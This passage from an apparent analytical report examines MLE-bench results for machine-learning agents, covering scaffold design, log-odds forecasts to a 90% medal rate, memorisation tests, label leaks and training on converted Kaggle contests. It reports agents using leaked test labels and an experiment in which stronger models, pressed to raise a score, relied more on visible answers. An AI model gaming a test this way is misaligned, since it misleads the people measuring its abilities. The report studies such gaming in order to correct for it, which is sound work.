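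PiEvolve's extra 12 hours helped most on contests of medium complexity. Its medal rate rose by 13 points on MLE-bench's 38 medium-complexity contests, compared with 6 points on the 22 low-complexity contests and 4 points on the 15 high-complexity ones. This is plausibly because it could already finish most of the easy contests in 12 hours, and lacked the ability to win most of the hard ones however long it worked.

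Extra hardware seems to help agents more than it used to. The Decoder reported that additional GPU power had little effect in OpenAI's 2024 tests. Two years later, the Huawei team estimated that *ScienceFlow* would have lost almost seven points with one GPU instead of two, based on records of which contests had used both, without running the agent again. A second GPU helps only when an agent trains large models or several at once, and early agents often gave up long before that point. If this explains the change, better models make extra computing more useful, and the gains in the table can't be added up as separate causes.

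### How scaffolds search for better programs

Most of the scaffolds in the record have the model write many programs and build on the better ones. AIDE organises these programs as a tree. It first prompts the model for a few independent drafts, runs each one and records its validation score, which is its score on training data the program set aside. AIDE then sends the model the error message from any draft that crashes so the model can fix it, and prompts for improvements to drafts that work, perhaps a different set of features or a larger model. Each fix or improvement becomes a new branch under the program it came from, so the agent can return to an earlier program if later changes don't help. At the end it submits the program with the best validation score.

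The scaffold also needs a rule for choosing which program to work on next. A greedy rule always picks the best so far, and can waste the whole day polishing a mediocre idea. A common alternative, called UCB1, gives each branch a bonus if the agent has rarely tried it:

value = *x* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *x* is the branch's average score, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, *N* is the number of tries across all branches, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *N* is 20 and *c* is 0.2. A branch that averages 0.80 over ten tries has a value of 0.91, while one that averages 0.70 over two tries has a value of 0.94. The agent therefore works on the second branch, even though its average score is lower. ML-Master explores its tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that often use a rule like this.

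Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Baidu system in which several agents first write a varied pool of programs. The system groups similar programs together and distributes the groups among separate populations, called islands. On each island, the model alters one program (mutation) or combines parts of two (crossover), and the system scores the results and favours the better ones as parents for the next round. It also protects some variety so that one early success doesn't take over the island. The islands occasionally exchange programs, so crossover can join useful features from one island with a good way to combine models from another. FM Agent scored 43.6% on MLE-bench in October 2025.

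Li and colleagues designed the system for problems where checking a candidate solution is fairly easy and finding a good one is hard. Kaggle contests fit that description. Both kinds of search need an automatic score after every step, so gains in medal rate that come from better search may not carry over to work without such a score.

### How much scaffold a strong model needs

These scaffolds were built when models could only return text, so another program had to run the code and report what happened. Newer models can work in a coding environment, where they read files, run commands and fix their own errors. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested how much of a scaffold, which they call a "harness", still helps. They held the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added one feature at a time.

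Access to a coding environment had by far the largest effect on scores. Even Gemma 4, a weaker model, did better when it could use a shell and files than when it had to write a complete program in a single reply.

Brilliantov and colleagues then let the agent work for 24 hours under four search rules: always continue from the latest program, always continue from the best one, follow UCB1, or start afresh each time. No rule did significantly better than another. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points in favour of UCB1 over fresh starts (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

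Next they removed the search. Their simplest agent, Malena, is one long session in which the model chooses what to try and gets a brief prompt to continue whenever it stops. It earned significantly more medals than any of the four search rules. It was also better at choosing among its own submissions. The one it chose was only 1.9 percentile points below its best, compared with 6.8 points for fresh starts, perhaps because it used the same validation method throughout.

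Adding more agents did not help either. On 14 contests, Malena's medal rate was 55.7% when it worked alone, 45.2% when it could delegate work to assistants, 52.4% when three copies ran side by side on the same machine, and 33.3% when the three copies could also message one another. With so few contests, only the last result is clearly worse than Malena working alone.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published scaffolds, including MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, on 30 contests. Using GLM 5.2, a strong open model, Malena earned medals in 62.5% of attempts, and the best of the other scaffolds did so in 47.1%. Across all the strong models they tried, no published scaffold was significantly better than Malena. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model than the others, MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the confidence intervals overlapped. This fits the idea that a scaffold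 makes up for abilities the model lacks.

An experiment in *ScienceFlow* shows that the Huawei team's agent, given the rest of its design, needs the part that lets it return to earlier saved work. Without that part, its medal rate on the 22 low-complexity contests fell from 80.3% to 66.7%. This seems to contradict the point above, but a plain session might not need the part at all, and only the comparison with Malena tests that.

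Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their confidence intervals are wide and that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals. They also didn't test every way a scaffold can help. Jin and colleagues gave an agent written advice drawn from 148 past Kaggle contests and tested it on 12 others that could not have influenced the advice. The advice more than doubled the agent's average normalised score, and it still helped when they switched to a stronger model. So outside knowledge may still help agents when elaborate search no longer does.

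In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) think the important design work is moving from the agent's workflow to its environment, such as permissions, budgets and protected grading. Their agent earned medals in 85.7% of a subset of MLE-bench, against 71.4% for the previous best. Those figures are six-sevenths and five-sevenths, so the difference could be as small as one contest out of seven.

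The harness study suggests that part of the rise in scores in 2025 came from people learning to work around models' weaknesses. That source of growth shrinks as the weaknesses disappear. The gains from new models are more likely to continue, and they are the gains a forecast of research automation would need to track.

### Extending the line to 90%

A simple forecast draws a straight line through two scores in log-odds and finds when it reaches 2.20, which corresponds to 90%. For the series with all entries, the gain is 1.25 − (−1.58) = 2.83 over 15.9 months, or 0.18 a month. At that rate, the remaining 0.94 would take just over five months.

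| | All entries | Entries not marked as using label leaks |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 17.1% on 8 October 2024 | 17.1% on 8 October 2024 |
| Last score | 77.8% on 3 February 2026 | 61.3% on 14 February 2026 |
| Gain in log-odds per month | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Forecast for mid-August 2026 | 92% | 77% |
| Date of reaching 90% | July 2026 | April 2027 |

The two forecasts are nine months apart, and the only difference between them is whether Disarray counts.

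The first forecast had failed by August 2026, when the highest published score was 80.0%, just two points above Disarray's from six months earlier. The second forecast, 77%, was much better. It falls between the 73.3% and 80.0% in *Praxist*, although it is well above the 70.2% in *ScienceFlow*. This weakly supports leaving out the marked entries, but it is only one comparison, and the August scores come from different hardware and different rules for choosing a result.

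It is hard to say whether progress has slowed, because the answer depends on which score is compared with February's 61.3%. August's 70.2% implies a gain of about 0.07 in log-odds a month, roughly half the earlier rate, while 80.0% implies about 0.15, slightly faster than before. The pause also removed much of the reason to enter, so some groups with good agents may not have published anything.

A line through two points also has no error bars, and small choices about which scores and dates to use can shift its forecast by months. PiEvolve reached 61.3% on 5 January, almost six weeks before MLEvolve did. Using that date moves the forecast for reaching 90% from April 2027 to late January 2027. If the line ends in August 2026 instead, it reaches 90% in February 2027 with the 80.0% score, in June with Claude Code's 73.3%, and in August with the 70.2% score. A forecaster could reasonably say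 "sometime in 2027", but could not be much more precise.

### What the best entry hides

A line fitted to the record tracks only the best entry at each date, and the record can rise just because more teams enter. Suppose the scores of different teams have a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of three teams will then average about 7 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 15 points above it, even if the typical agent hasn't changed. During the period of the fit, the MLE-bench leaderboard grew from one group's tests to entries from more than a dozen groups.

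The effort behind a single entry varies too. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, an agent that saves lessons from its earlier runs. On the 22 low-complexity contests in MLE-bench Lite, it earned medals in 40.9% when it started with no saved lessons and 77.3% after a long campaign of repeated runs. A reader who saw only the second figure and its 12-hour time limit would badly underestimate the work behind it. The 80.0% in *Praxist* also draws on many attempts. The paper reports the highest-scoring attempt for each contest that passed an integrity check, and that check rejected 90,423 attempts. If attempts were ranked by official test score, as the description suggests, 80.0% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect from one run.

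Ensembles make it harder to attribute a score to any one model. Disarray combined Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Its score might reflect one excellent model or four moderately good ones that catch each other's mistakes, and these two explanations imply different forecasts for the next generation of models.

The leaderboard lists running time but not cost. Its entries used hardware ranging from one V100, a chip from 2017, to two much faster H100s. *Praxist* is unusual in reporting model costs, which were $3,054 for its own agent and $38,370 for Claude Code, or about $41 and $512 per contest. Its agent used a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so spending more evidently doesn't guarantee a better score. But a fit to medal rates doesn't show whether the record rose because people spent more or rose at constant cost, which are different kinds of progress.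 It also doesn't show whether a given score became cheaper to reach, which could matter a great deal to a company deciding how much research to automate.

Scores are already levelling off in the easier contests. *ScienceFlow* lists six results from five agents that all scored 80.3% on MLE-bench Lite. When MLEvolve moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its Lite score stayed the same, and all of its improvement came from the harder contests. Higher Lite scores are possible, since *Praxist* reports 90.9%. The entry by warlockee also reports 90.9%, or 20 medals in 22 contests, but it replaces the official taxi-fare contest with a beginners' contest called Spaceship Titanic. The agent won no medal in the taxi-fare contest, which warlockee blames on a fault in the grader, so it earned 19 medals on the official set, or 86.4%.

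Winning some of the remaining medals may depend little on ability. In a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams share a perfect score, and *MLE-World* notes that an agent scoring 0.99996 out of 1 gets no medal. Other contests in the benchmark have faulty test data. If ten of the 75 contests were out of reach, the medal rate would level off at 86.7% and never reach 90%. The log-odds fit assumes a ceiling of 100%, and the early scores contain almost no information about the real ceiling.

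The second version of MLE-bench should fix some of these contests, but forecasters can't simply add its scores to the existing trend. Repairing the label leaks will lower some scores, and repairing the faulty test sets may raise others. Running a few of the same agents on both versions would show how much the repairs change the scores.

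## Contamination by solutions and answers already seen

The descriptions of MLE-bench's 75 contests, much of their data and many of the winners' explanations are still online. *AutoMind* (2025), which presents a data science agent, points out that most of the contests date from before 2023 and several from 2018 or earlier. The training data of current language models therefore probably includes text about these contests, so an agent's medal rate may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

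Four things can inflate a score in this way:

1. The model memorised some of the data or the test answers.
2. The model memorised strategies that won the contest, from forum posts and published code.
3. The files prepared for the agent reveal the test answers (a label leak).
4. Developers deliberately trained the model on competition tasks.

A label leak is a fault in the test, unrelated to what the model has read, but it distorts the score in the same direction as contamination.

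### Memorised answers and memorised strategies

Language models can memorise whole tables. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model (the version not yet trained to follow instructions) the first few rows of the dataset for Kaggle's Titanic contest, and it reproduced several more. The risk also applies to MLE-bench, because many of its test sets come from data that Kaggle published with the answers included. *CoMind* (2025) warns of a less obvious danger, that an agent may download a public dataset or a ready-made model that incorporates those test rows, and it therefore restricts its agent's access to public datasets.

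MLE-bench forbids agents from filling in answers from memory, and a tool based on GPT-4o checks their logs for violations. Recalling thousands of individual answers is also difficult, so this kind of memorisation probably adds little to most scores.

Memorised strategies are harder to detect. Winners often explain on Kaggle's forums which models they used and how they combined them, and an agent that remembers such a post can skip weeks of trial and error without breaking any rule. Chan and colleagues disqualify any agent whose code is more than 60% similar to one of the top 50 public notebooks for the contest, but an agent can write new code for an old idea, and they acknowledge that such reuse is difficult to detect.

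Deciding which strategies an agent should be allowed to remember is also hard. Human experts read old solutions too, and knowing a trick that works in many contests is part of the skill. In a contest on detecting blindness from eye images, Brilliantov and colleagues ran their agent Malena on two different models, and both times it arrived at pseudo-labelling, in which the agent's models guess labels for the unlabelled test images and then train on those guesses. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, but they also describe pseudo-labelling as a technique from the Kaggle community. Descriptions of it may have been in the training data of both models, and the code would look the same whether the technique was rediscovered or remembered.

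### MLE-bench's two tests for memorisation

Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4o owed its medals to memory. The first test used the fact that models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chan and colleagues defined a model's familiarity with a document of *n* tokens as the average probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

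familiarity = (1/*n*) Σ P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Chan and colleagues measured a model's familiarity with a document as the average probability the model gave to the document's tokens. For each Kaggle contest, they averaged the familiarity of GPT-4o's base model with the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners. They found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's score, scaled so that Kaggle's sample submission scored 0 and the gold-medal threshold scored 1.

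The second test used descriptions of all 75 contests rewritten by hand to be harder to recognise, without the contest's name, references to Kaggle or any text the agent did not need. If GPT-4o was matching familiar problems to remembered solutions, its medal rate should have fallen. Over ten runs with AIDE, it earned medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

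Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had minimal effects on their results, although they don't rule out subtler effects or guarantee the same for later models. Their conclusion seems fair for GPT-4o in 2024, but both tests have weaknesses that matter for a forecast.

The familiarity test compares contests with one another, so it would show no correlation if GPT-4o had read about all 75 and this helped it about equally in each. The measure also mixes memory with predictability, since a model gives high probabilities to plain, conventional prose even when it has never seen it.

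The rewriting test changed the descriptions but not the data, so a model might still recognise a contest from its column names or images. Even if it doesn't, a model that has read how somebody won a contest on identifying whales can use the same method on an anonymous task with the same goal.

The rewriting test is also imprecise. Its two figures are nearly equal, but their standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. Disguising the contests could therefore have reduced the number of medals GPT-4o won by more than a quarter without the test detecting it.

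The biggest limitation is that GPT-4o was a weak agent. It failed to produce a valid submission in nearly half of its attempts, so it could not have made much use of a winning strategy even if it had memorised one. A stronger model that had memorised the same strategy could carry it out. Chan and colleagues ran neither test on o1-preview, which produced their headline score. They also tried to evaluate Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google's system kept blocking its output as recitation. The model might have been reproducing memorised solutions, although such filters may also block common code.

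### Later checks

Later studies have mostly compared agents' solutions with human ones. *MLE-STAR* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had copied ideas from top forum posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the agent's solution as sufficiently novel in all 75 pairs of posts and solutions. This is weak evidence because the posts came from only seven contests and both models belong to the same family.

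Brilliantov and colleagues ran a much larger check in 2026, comparing 1,350 human solutions to the 30 MLE-bench contests in their study with Malena's code, a total of 924,750 pairs of files. Ordinary similarity scores divide the code two files share by all the code in both, which would hide copying here because Malena's files are short and Kaggle notebooks are long. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of the smaller file also appeared in the larger one, along with the longest matching stretch.

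They also compared the human solutions with one another to see how much overlap to expect. A pair counted as suspicious if both measures exceeded the 95th percentile for human pairs, and no pair with a Malena solution did. At the 99th percentile, the overlap was 2% between Malena and a human and 45% between two humans. Kaggle competitors often build on one another's published code, so overlapping less than they do is a weak test, but 2% is also low in absolute terms.

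Next, they converted pieces of code into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, even if the wording differs. By one measure, Malena's typical solution was slightly closer to a human solution for the same contest (0.77) than two human solutions were to each other (0.74). But its closest matches, where copying would show up, were less similar than the closest human pairs (0.92 against 0.97 at the 99th percentile).

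Their last argument is that a model that had memorised complete solutions should do almost as well writing a program in one go as when it can explore the data and run code. Their scaffold experiments showed that models do far worse in one go. This is good evidence against memorised programs, but it doesn't rule out remembered strategies. A model would still have to adapt a remembered strategy to the files and debug the code, and a coding environment helps with that too.

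Together, these checks indicate that wholesale copying is unlikely. They provide much less evidence about whether models reuse strategies they have already seen. Each study also used a different method on a different model, so their results can't be combined to show whether contamination is rising or falling.

*AgentGA* (2026), which presents an agent that improves programs by evolution, does not measure the size of the contamination effect and relies on comparisons between agents that use the same model. Because both agents share the same training data, any difference in their performance must come from something other than contamination. This is a sensible way to compare scaffolds, but a forecaster compares models from different years, which were trained on different data.

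A more direct solution is to test models only on contests that began after their knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. *TML-Bench* (2026) does this with Kaggle contests, the earliest from late October 2025, and turns off internet access. The method needs a constant supply of new contests because newer models will have later cutoffs.

### Label leaks and other defects

In four of MLE-bench's 75 contests, the files given to the agent reveal the test answers. The preparation program for a gesture-recognition contest copied labelled recordings into the test set. The program for a smartphone-location contest left in the reference measurements used to calculate the answers, and the one for a kidney-tissue contest included the outlines that agents were supposed to find. In the fourth contest, agents must predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, and one of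 the data fields reveals the outcome.

Other defects make contests easier or harder without revealing the answers. In a speech contest, the same speakers appear in the training and test sets, and the test set contains many more kinds of label than it should. A chemistry contest lacks the structures of the molecules agents must make predictions about. In three more contests, the best and median human scores are so close that a medal depends on tiny differences in score. The maintainers postponed the repairs until version two so that existing leaderboard entries would stay comparable.

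Each contest is worth 1.3 points of the full medal rate, so the four label leaks could add at most 5.3 points. That is about a third of Disarray's lead over the best unmarked entries in February 2026. LoongFlow, the other entry marked as using label leaks, scored 62.7%, barely more than the best unmarked ones. The known leaks therefore can't account for most of the rise in scores since 2024. They matter more in a small subset such as MLE-bench Lite, where the pizza contest alone is worth 4.5 points.

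Since late April 2025, the leaderboard's maintainers have marked an entry when the team that submitted it reports that its agent used leaked labels. This relies on teams to check for such use and report it honestly, so an unmarked entry may come from a team that never checked. An agent can find the answers while looking through the folder it was given, even if nobody intended it to, and a long run produces far more logs than most people will read.

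Stronger models may also exploit leaks more often. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment with 34 tasks and 13 agents. A user could see only the agent's score on a public file that included the answers, and kept pressing the agent to raise it. The stronger models used the visible answers more. If the same holds for MLE-bench, the same faulty files will inflate scores more as models improve.

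Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the gesture, smartphone, kidney and chemistry contests before comparing Malena with other agents. They changed only the files that agents receive, not the test answers or how the data was split. The medal rates in that comparison are therefore less exposed to this kind of contamination than most leaderboard entries.

### Training agents on converted competitions

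Developers increasingly train models on large collections of old Kaggle competitions. In one of the most thorough examples, described in *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 11,649 competitions and used a team of agents to select suitable ones, download the data, create a hidden test set and write a grading program. After a human review, they kept 154 tasks. They added 134 from MLE-Dojo, after removing any that overlapped with MLE-bench.

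They then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three stages. It first learned from examples of general coding and tool use, and then imitated successful runs by a stronger model on competition tasks and scientific problems. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks itself and received a reward after each experiment. The reward was −1 for a program that crashed because of the model's own error, about −0.4 for a valid submission below the medal threshold, about 1 for bronze or silver, and about 2 for gold, with a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the score had improved.

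On MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate rose from 37.9% to 47.0% after the general examples, to 62.1% after the imitation stage and to 72.7% after reinforcement learning. About a quarter of the gain came from general practice with code and tools. The final score equals those of the much larger GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Others invent new tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes SandMLE, a method from Meta that starts from 60 MLE-bench contests outside the Lite set. It extracts the structure of each contest, applies it to a new subject and generates artificial data according to a hidden rule. A contest on classifying animal photographs might become one on road damage. SandMLE produced 848 training tasks. Each has at most 200 examples, which cuts the time a program takes to run from 196 seconds to about 14 and makes it practical for a model to learn from thousands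 of its own attempts.

The table shows results before and after training for the model in *MLExpert* and for Qwen3-30B, the largest model trained with SandMLE. Claude Code, ReAct, AIRA, AIDE and MLE-Agent are scaffolds.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLExpert* | MLE-bench Lite, own scaffold | 37.9% | 72.7% |
| *MLExpert* | MLE-bench Lite, Claude Code | 42.4% | 69.7% |
| *MLExpert* | Clearly beating published scientific results (NatureBench Lite) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
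| *MLExpert* | Designing a scaffold for a small model that solves maths problems | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| *MLExpert* | Improving parts of algorithms (12 tasks, average score) | 0.322 | 0.425 |
| SandMLE | MLE-bench Lite, ReAct | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| SandMLE | MLE-bench Lite, AIRA | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| SandMLE | MLE-bench Lite, AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| SandMLE | MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent (HumanRank) | 29.1 | 38.6 |
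| SandMLE | MLE-Dojo, AIDE (HumanRank) | 26.0 | 28.7 |

On one reading, the models have become better at engineering. They improved on contests that were not in their training data, and usually kept the gain in a different scaffold. The maths result is the best evidence of transfer, because the task looks quite unlike a Kaggle contest. The trained model had to write a program that controls how a smaller model answers competition problems, and Du and colleagues tested the program on problems from years it had not used. The gains on parts of algorithms also spanned several fields, although four of the 12 tasks accounted for almost 90% of the total gain.

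On the other reading, the models have mainly learned the format of the test. Du and colleagues based their reward on medal thresholds like those in MLE-bench. They also built their scientific training tasks by NatureBench's method, though from different papers, so the NatureBench result doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar kind of task. In the *Synthetic Sandbox* experiments, a version of Qwen3-30B trained only to imitate another model's runs had clearly fitted to a format. With MLE-Agent, it produced valid submissions in 17.7% of MLE-Dojo tasks, compared with 71.0% before training. Reinforcement learning with SandMLE avoided this drop, but its gains depended on the scaffold and some were close to zero.

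The evidence favours a mixture of the two. Training on competitions seems to teach a real and fairly general skill, improving a program when an automatic score is available, but it may still raise Kaggle scores more than it raises other abilities. The model in *MLExpert* matched Kimi K3 on MLE-bench Lite, but on NatureBench Lite it clearly beat only five published results, while Kimi K3 clearly beat seven. On the maths task it did slightly better than Kimi K3. With ten scientific tasks and a single run, these comparisons can't show how large the mismatch is.

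Training sets also need to be checked for overlap with the test. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trains on 45 contests from MLE-Dojo and tests on 14 others, partly to avoid contamination in MLE-bench. Two of the 45, on spotting cacti and on pizza requests, are also in MLE-bench Lite. The overlap does no harm in that study, but a model trained on the same list and scored on MLE-bench Lite would already have trained on two of its 22 contests. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a system that divides the data of finished Kaggle contests into new training and test sets. Its developers say that a pool of tasks they can keep refreshing reduces overfitting to any one benchmark. The system also makes training on Kaggle-style tasks easy and routine.

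### Constant and growing contamination

A forecaster can tolerate a lot of contamination if it stays constant. Suppose agents' true medal rate, meaning the rate on equally hard contests they have never seen, rises from 40% to 60% in a year. Suppose also that an agent always wins a medal in a contaminated contest. If a share *k* of the contests is contaminated, then

measured medal rate = *k* + (1 − *k*) × true medal rate

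The table compares three cases, using a straight line in log-odds to forecast when the measured rate will reach 90%.

| Share of contests contaminated | Measured rate at the start | Measured rate after a year | Gain in log-odds per month | Further months until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 0.068 | 27 |
| 20% throughout | 52% | 68% | 0.056 | 26 |
| Rising from 0% to 20% | 40% | 68% | 0.097 | 15 |

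Constant contamination makes the score 8 to 12 points too high all year, but hardly changes the forecast date. Growing contamination makes progress look over 40% faster than it is, and moves the forecast date almost a year earlier. After a year both cases show the same score of 68%, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the latest score alone. Growing contamination can also produce an upward trend when there is no real progress. If the true rate stayed at 40% while the contaminated share rose from 0% to 30%, the measured rate would climb to 58%.

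Other benchmarks give some reason to expect contamination to grow. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared models on maths competition problems from before and after their knowledge cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems, and only 20% of the problems postdated its January 2025 cutoff. Some competitions showed no such effect or the opposite one, perhaps because problems vary in difficulty from year to year. A fixed set of problems can only become more exposed as cutoffs move later.

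OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had published 18 months earlier, because the benchmark was "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting progress in coding abilities is part of its safety framework. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that contamination had worsened sharply within a month. It found that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into the training data of the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After answering the first question of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model wrote out the next three questions in order.

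None of these results measures contamination in Kaggle contests, where it has arguably grown less. Most of the winners' posts were already online when GPT-4o was trained, so models may have absorbed nearly all the useful material before the MLE-bench series began in October 2024. Memorised strategies would then have raised all scores in the series by roughly the same amount. But later models are much better at carrying out memorised strategies, and training on converted contests has become common since the series began. Both changes would inflate later scores more, even if models had learned nothing new about the 75 contests.

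Forecasters could test whether contamination is growing by running each new generation of models on the old contests and on a matched set that began after that generation's training cutoff, as *TML-Bench* requires. If the gap between the two medal rates widens from one generation to the next, contamination accounts for part of the upward trend.

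## Which competitions are chosen, and how fair the comparison with past teams is

A model's medal rate on MLE-bench depends on which 75 contests OpenAI picked and on the tools the human teams had, even if the model had never seen any of the contests. An easier selection raises every score and changes the shape of the trend. If the human teams had worse tools than the agent, the agent's rank will overstate its skill.

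### From 5,673 contests to 75

Chan and colleagues started with the 5,673 completed contests in Kaggle's public archive. They dropped the community contests, which Kaggle's users set up, because Kaggle vets these less strictly. That left 586, which they screened by hand, keeping 75 for the benchmark and another seven for developers to practise on. At least two machine learning engineers from leading AI companies checked each contest in the final set.

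The table gives the main screening rules and the sort of contest each one tends to exclude.

| Rule | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|
| Winning a medal takes modern machine learning | Optimisation puzzles and contests that simpler methods can win |
| The description is enough to solve the task | Contests that competitors could only understand by reading the forum |
| The benchmark's own program can compute the metric | Contests that need a judge or a simulated opponent |
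| Training and test data come from the same distribution | Contests where the test conditions differ from the training conditions |
| The submission is a table of predictions | Games, written reports and other kinds of output |
| All the data are on Kaggle and the licence allows reuse | Contests that rely on outside data |

The rule about distributions removes a difficulty that often matters in practice. Jin and colleagues give an example from a contest to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels produce and consume. The contest releases its data day by day, and the newest figures are always two days old. In one run, an agent wrote a program that relied on figures from two hours before each prediction, which were in the training data but would not be available in real use. The program's average error was 29 when the agent checked it and 234 on the hidden test. A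 test set taken at random from the training file would probably not have exposed the mistake.

Kaggle has also moved from contests where teams upload predictions toward contests where it runs their programs on hidden data. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) reports that Kaggle held 26 medal contests of the upload kind in 2016 and none where it ran the programs. In 2024 it held three upload contests and 24 where it ran the programs. MLE-bench includes contests of both kinds but turns them all into upload contests, so the agent has the test inputs (without the answers) in its folder. Yao notes that the result of an upload contest doesn't show whether anyone checked that the method behind the predictions works on new data.

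Benchmarks of this kind normally keep only a small share of the available contests. Du and colleagues required at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data, and kept 154 of 11,649 contests for their training set, or 1.3%, the same share as MLE-bench. But two reasonable filters can produce very different results for the same agent. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on the company's own selection of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median team in only about 10% of MLE-bench's contests. The two measures aren't identical, but such a large gap suggests that MLE-bench's selection is much harder.

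### What the complexity labels estimate

Chan and colleagues labelled each contest Low, Medium or High by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The table shows the labels alongside medal rates for AIDE with o1-preview in October 2024 and MLEvolve in February 2026. The last two columns extrapolate from each pair of scores along a straight line in log-odds.

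| Label | Engineer's time | Contests | October 2024 | February 2026 | Gain in log-odds per month | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | 35.9% | 80.3% | 0.12 | August 2026 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 8.5% | 57.9% | 0.17 | January 2027 |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | 11.7% | 42.2% | 0.11 | February 2028 |
| All | | 75 | 17.1% | 61.3% | 0.13 | April 2027 |

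The labels are a rough guide to how hard it is to win a medal. In 2024, o1-preview did slightly better on High contests than on Medium ones. A sensible solution may be far from a medal-winning one, and a contest that takes a long time to set up may deter human entrants and so weaken the competition. Later agents have done worst on High contests, as expected.

Results also depend on the type of problem. Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview earned medals in 45.7% of attempts at turning one sequence into another, such as written text into its spoken form. The rate was 18.9% on tabular data and zero on object detection and on fine-tuning large language models. In the Low set, 18 of the 22 contests are familiar problems that involve tabular data or sorting images, text or sounds into categories. None involves object detection or training language models, although training language models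 is much closer to the work of an AI company than recognising dog breeds is.

### How the mix of contests decides the headline

The overall medal rate is a weighted average of the rates on the three sets:

medal rate = (22 × Low + 38 × Medium + 15 × High) / 75

Two agents with the same score on the Low set can therefore have very different totals. R&D-Agent with GPT-5, from September 2025, and Leeroo with Gemini 3 Pro, from December 2025, both scored 68.2% on the Low set, or 15 medals in 22 contests. R&D-Agent averaged eight medals on the Medium set and about three on the High set, while Leeroo averaged 17 and about six. Their overall medal rates were 35.1% and 50.7%.

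Some of this gap comes from attempts that produced no valid submission. *MARS* (2026), which presents another agent, reports that 33.3% of R&D-Agent's High attempts and 40.0% of Leeroo's produced a valid submission. Two-thirds of R&D-Agent's valid submissions earned medals, as did all of Leeroo's. Leeroo also had 24 hours per contest, compared with R&D-Agent's 12. Some runs were missing from Leeroo's entry, and the leaderboard counts these as failures, so its score may understate what it can do.

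Many groups report only the Low set, mainly because the full benchmark requires so much computing and storage. One pass through all 75 contests takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, and the data fill 3.3 terabytes, compared with 158 gigabytes for the Low set. Chan and colleagues themselves recommend the Low set to anyone without the resources to run the full benchmark. *AceGRPO* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on only the Low set's 22 contests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also uses only the Low set, runs the agents' programs without GPUs, and reports the average percentile instead of medals.

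A trend fitted to Low scores starts higher and levels off sooner. Comparing R&D-Agent with Leeroo on the Low set shows no change in over two months, but their overall scores differ by 15.6 points. The line through the Low scores reaches 90% about eight months before the line for all 75 contests, and about a year and a half before the line for the High set. The High set is probably the most relevant of the three to research, but it has only 15 contests, so each one counts for 6.7 points and the date when its line reaches 90% is very uncertain.

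Smaller subsets distort the results further, especially if researchers choose them based on agents' past performance. *MLE-World* uses 17 of the 22 Low contests, leaving out five in which its agents rarely make progress. This is sensible for comparing search methods, but it removes the contests where future improvement would be easiest to see. To avoid a one-sided choice, Xin and colleagues sorted the Low contests by how often earlier agents had won medals, then drew two easy, two medium and three hard ones. Their 85.7% is therefore a score for seven contests chosen for balance, and shouldn't be plotted on the same graph as a score for all 22.

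A single unusual contest can also dominate the results from a small set. In *MLE-World*'s experiments, 17 of 18 submissions to a contest on detecting insults won gold. Only 50 teams had entered that contest, so a place in the top five was enough for gold.

### Crowded leaderboards and the limit set by noise

In MLE-bench's contest on spotting cacti, 150 teams (about an eighth of the field) have perfect scores, and an improvement of 0.00004 can move an agent from just behind them to joint first. After that, no improvement in its model can raise its rank. By contrast, where the leaders' scores are far apart, an agent can improve a great deal without overtaking anyone.

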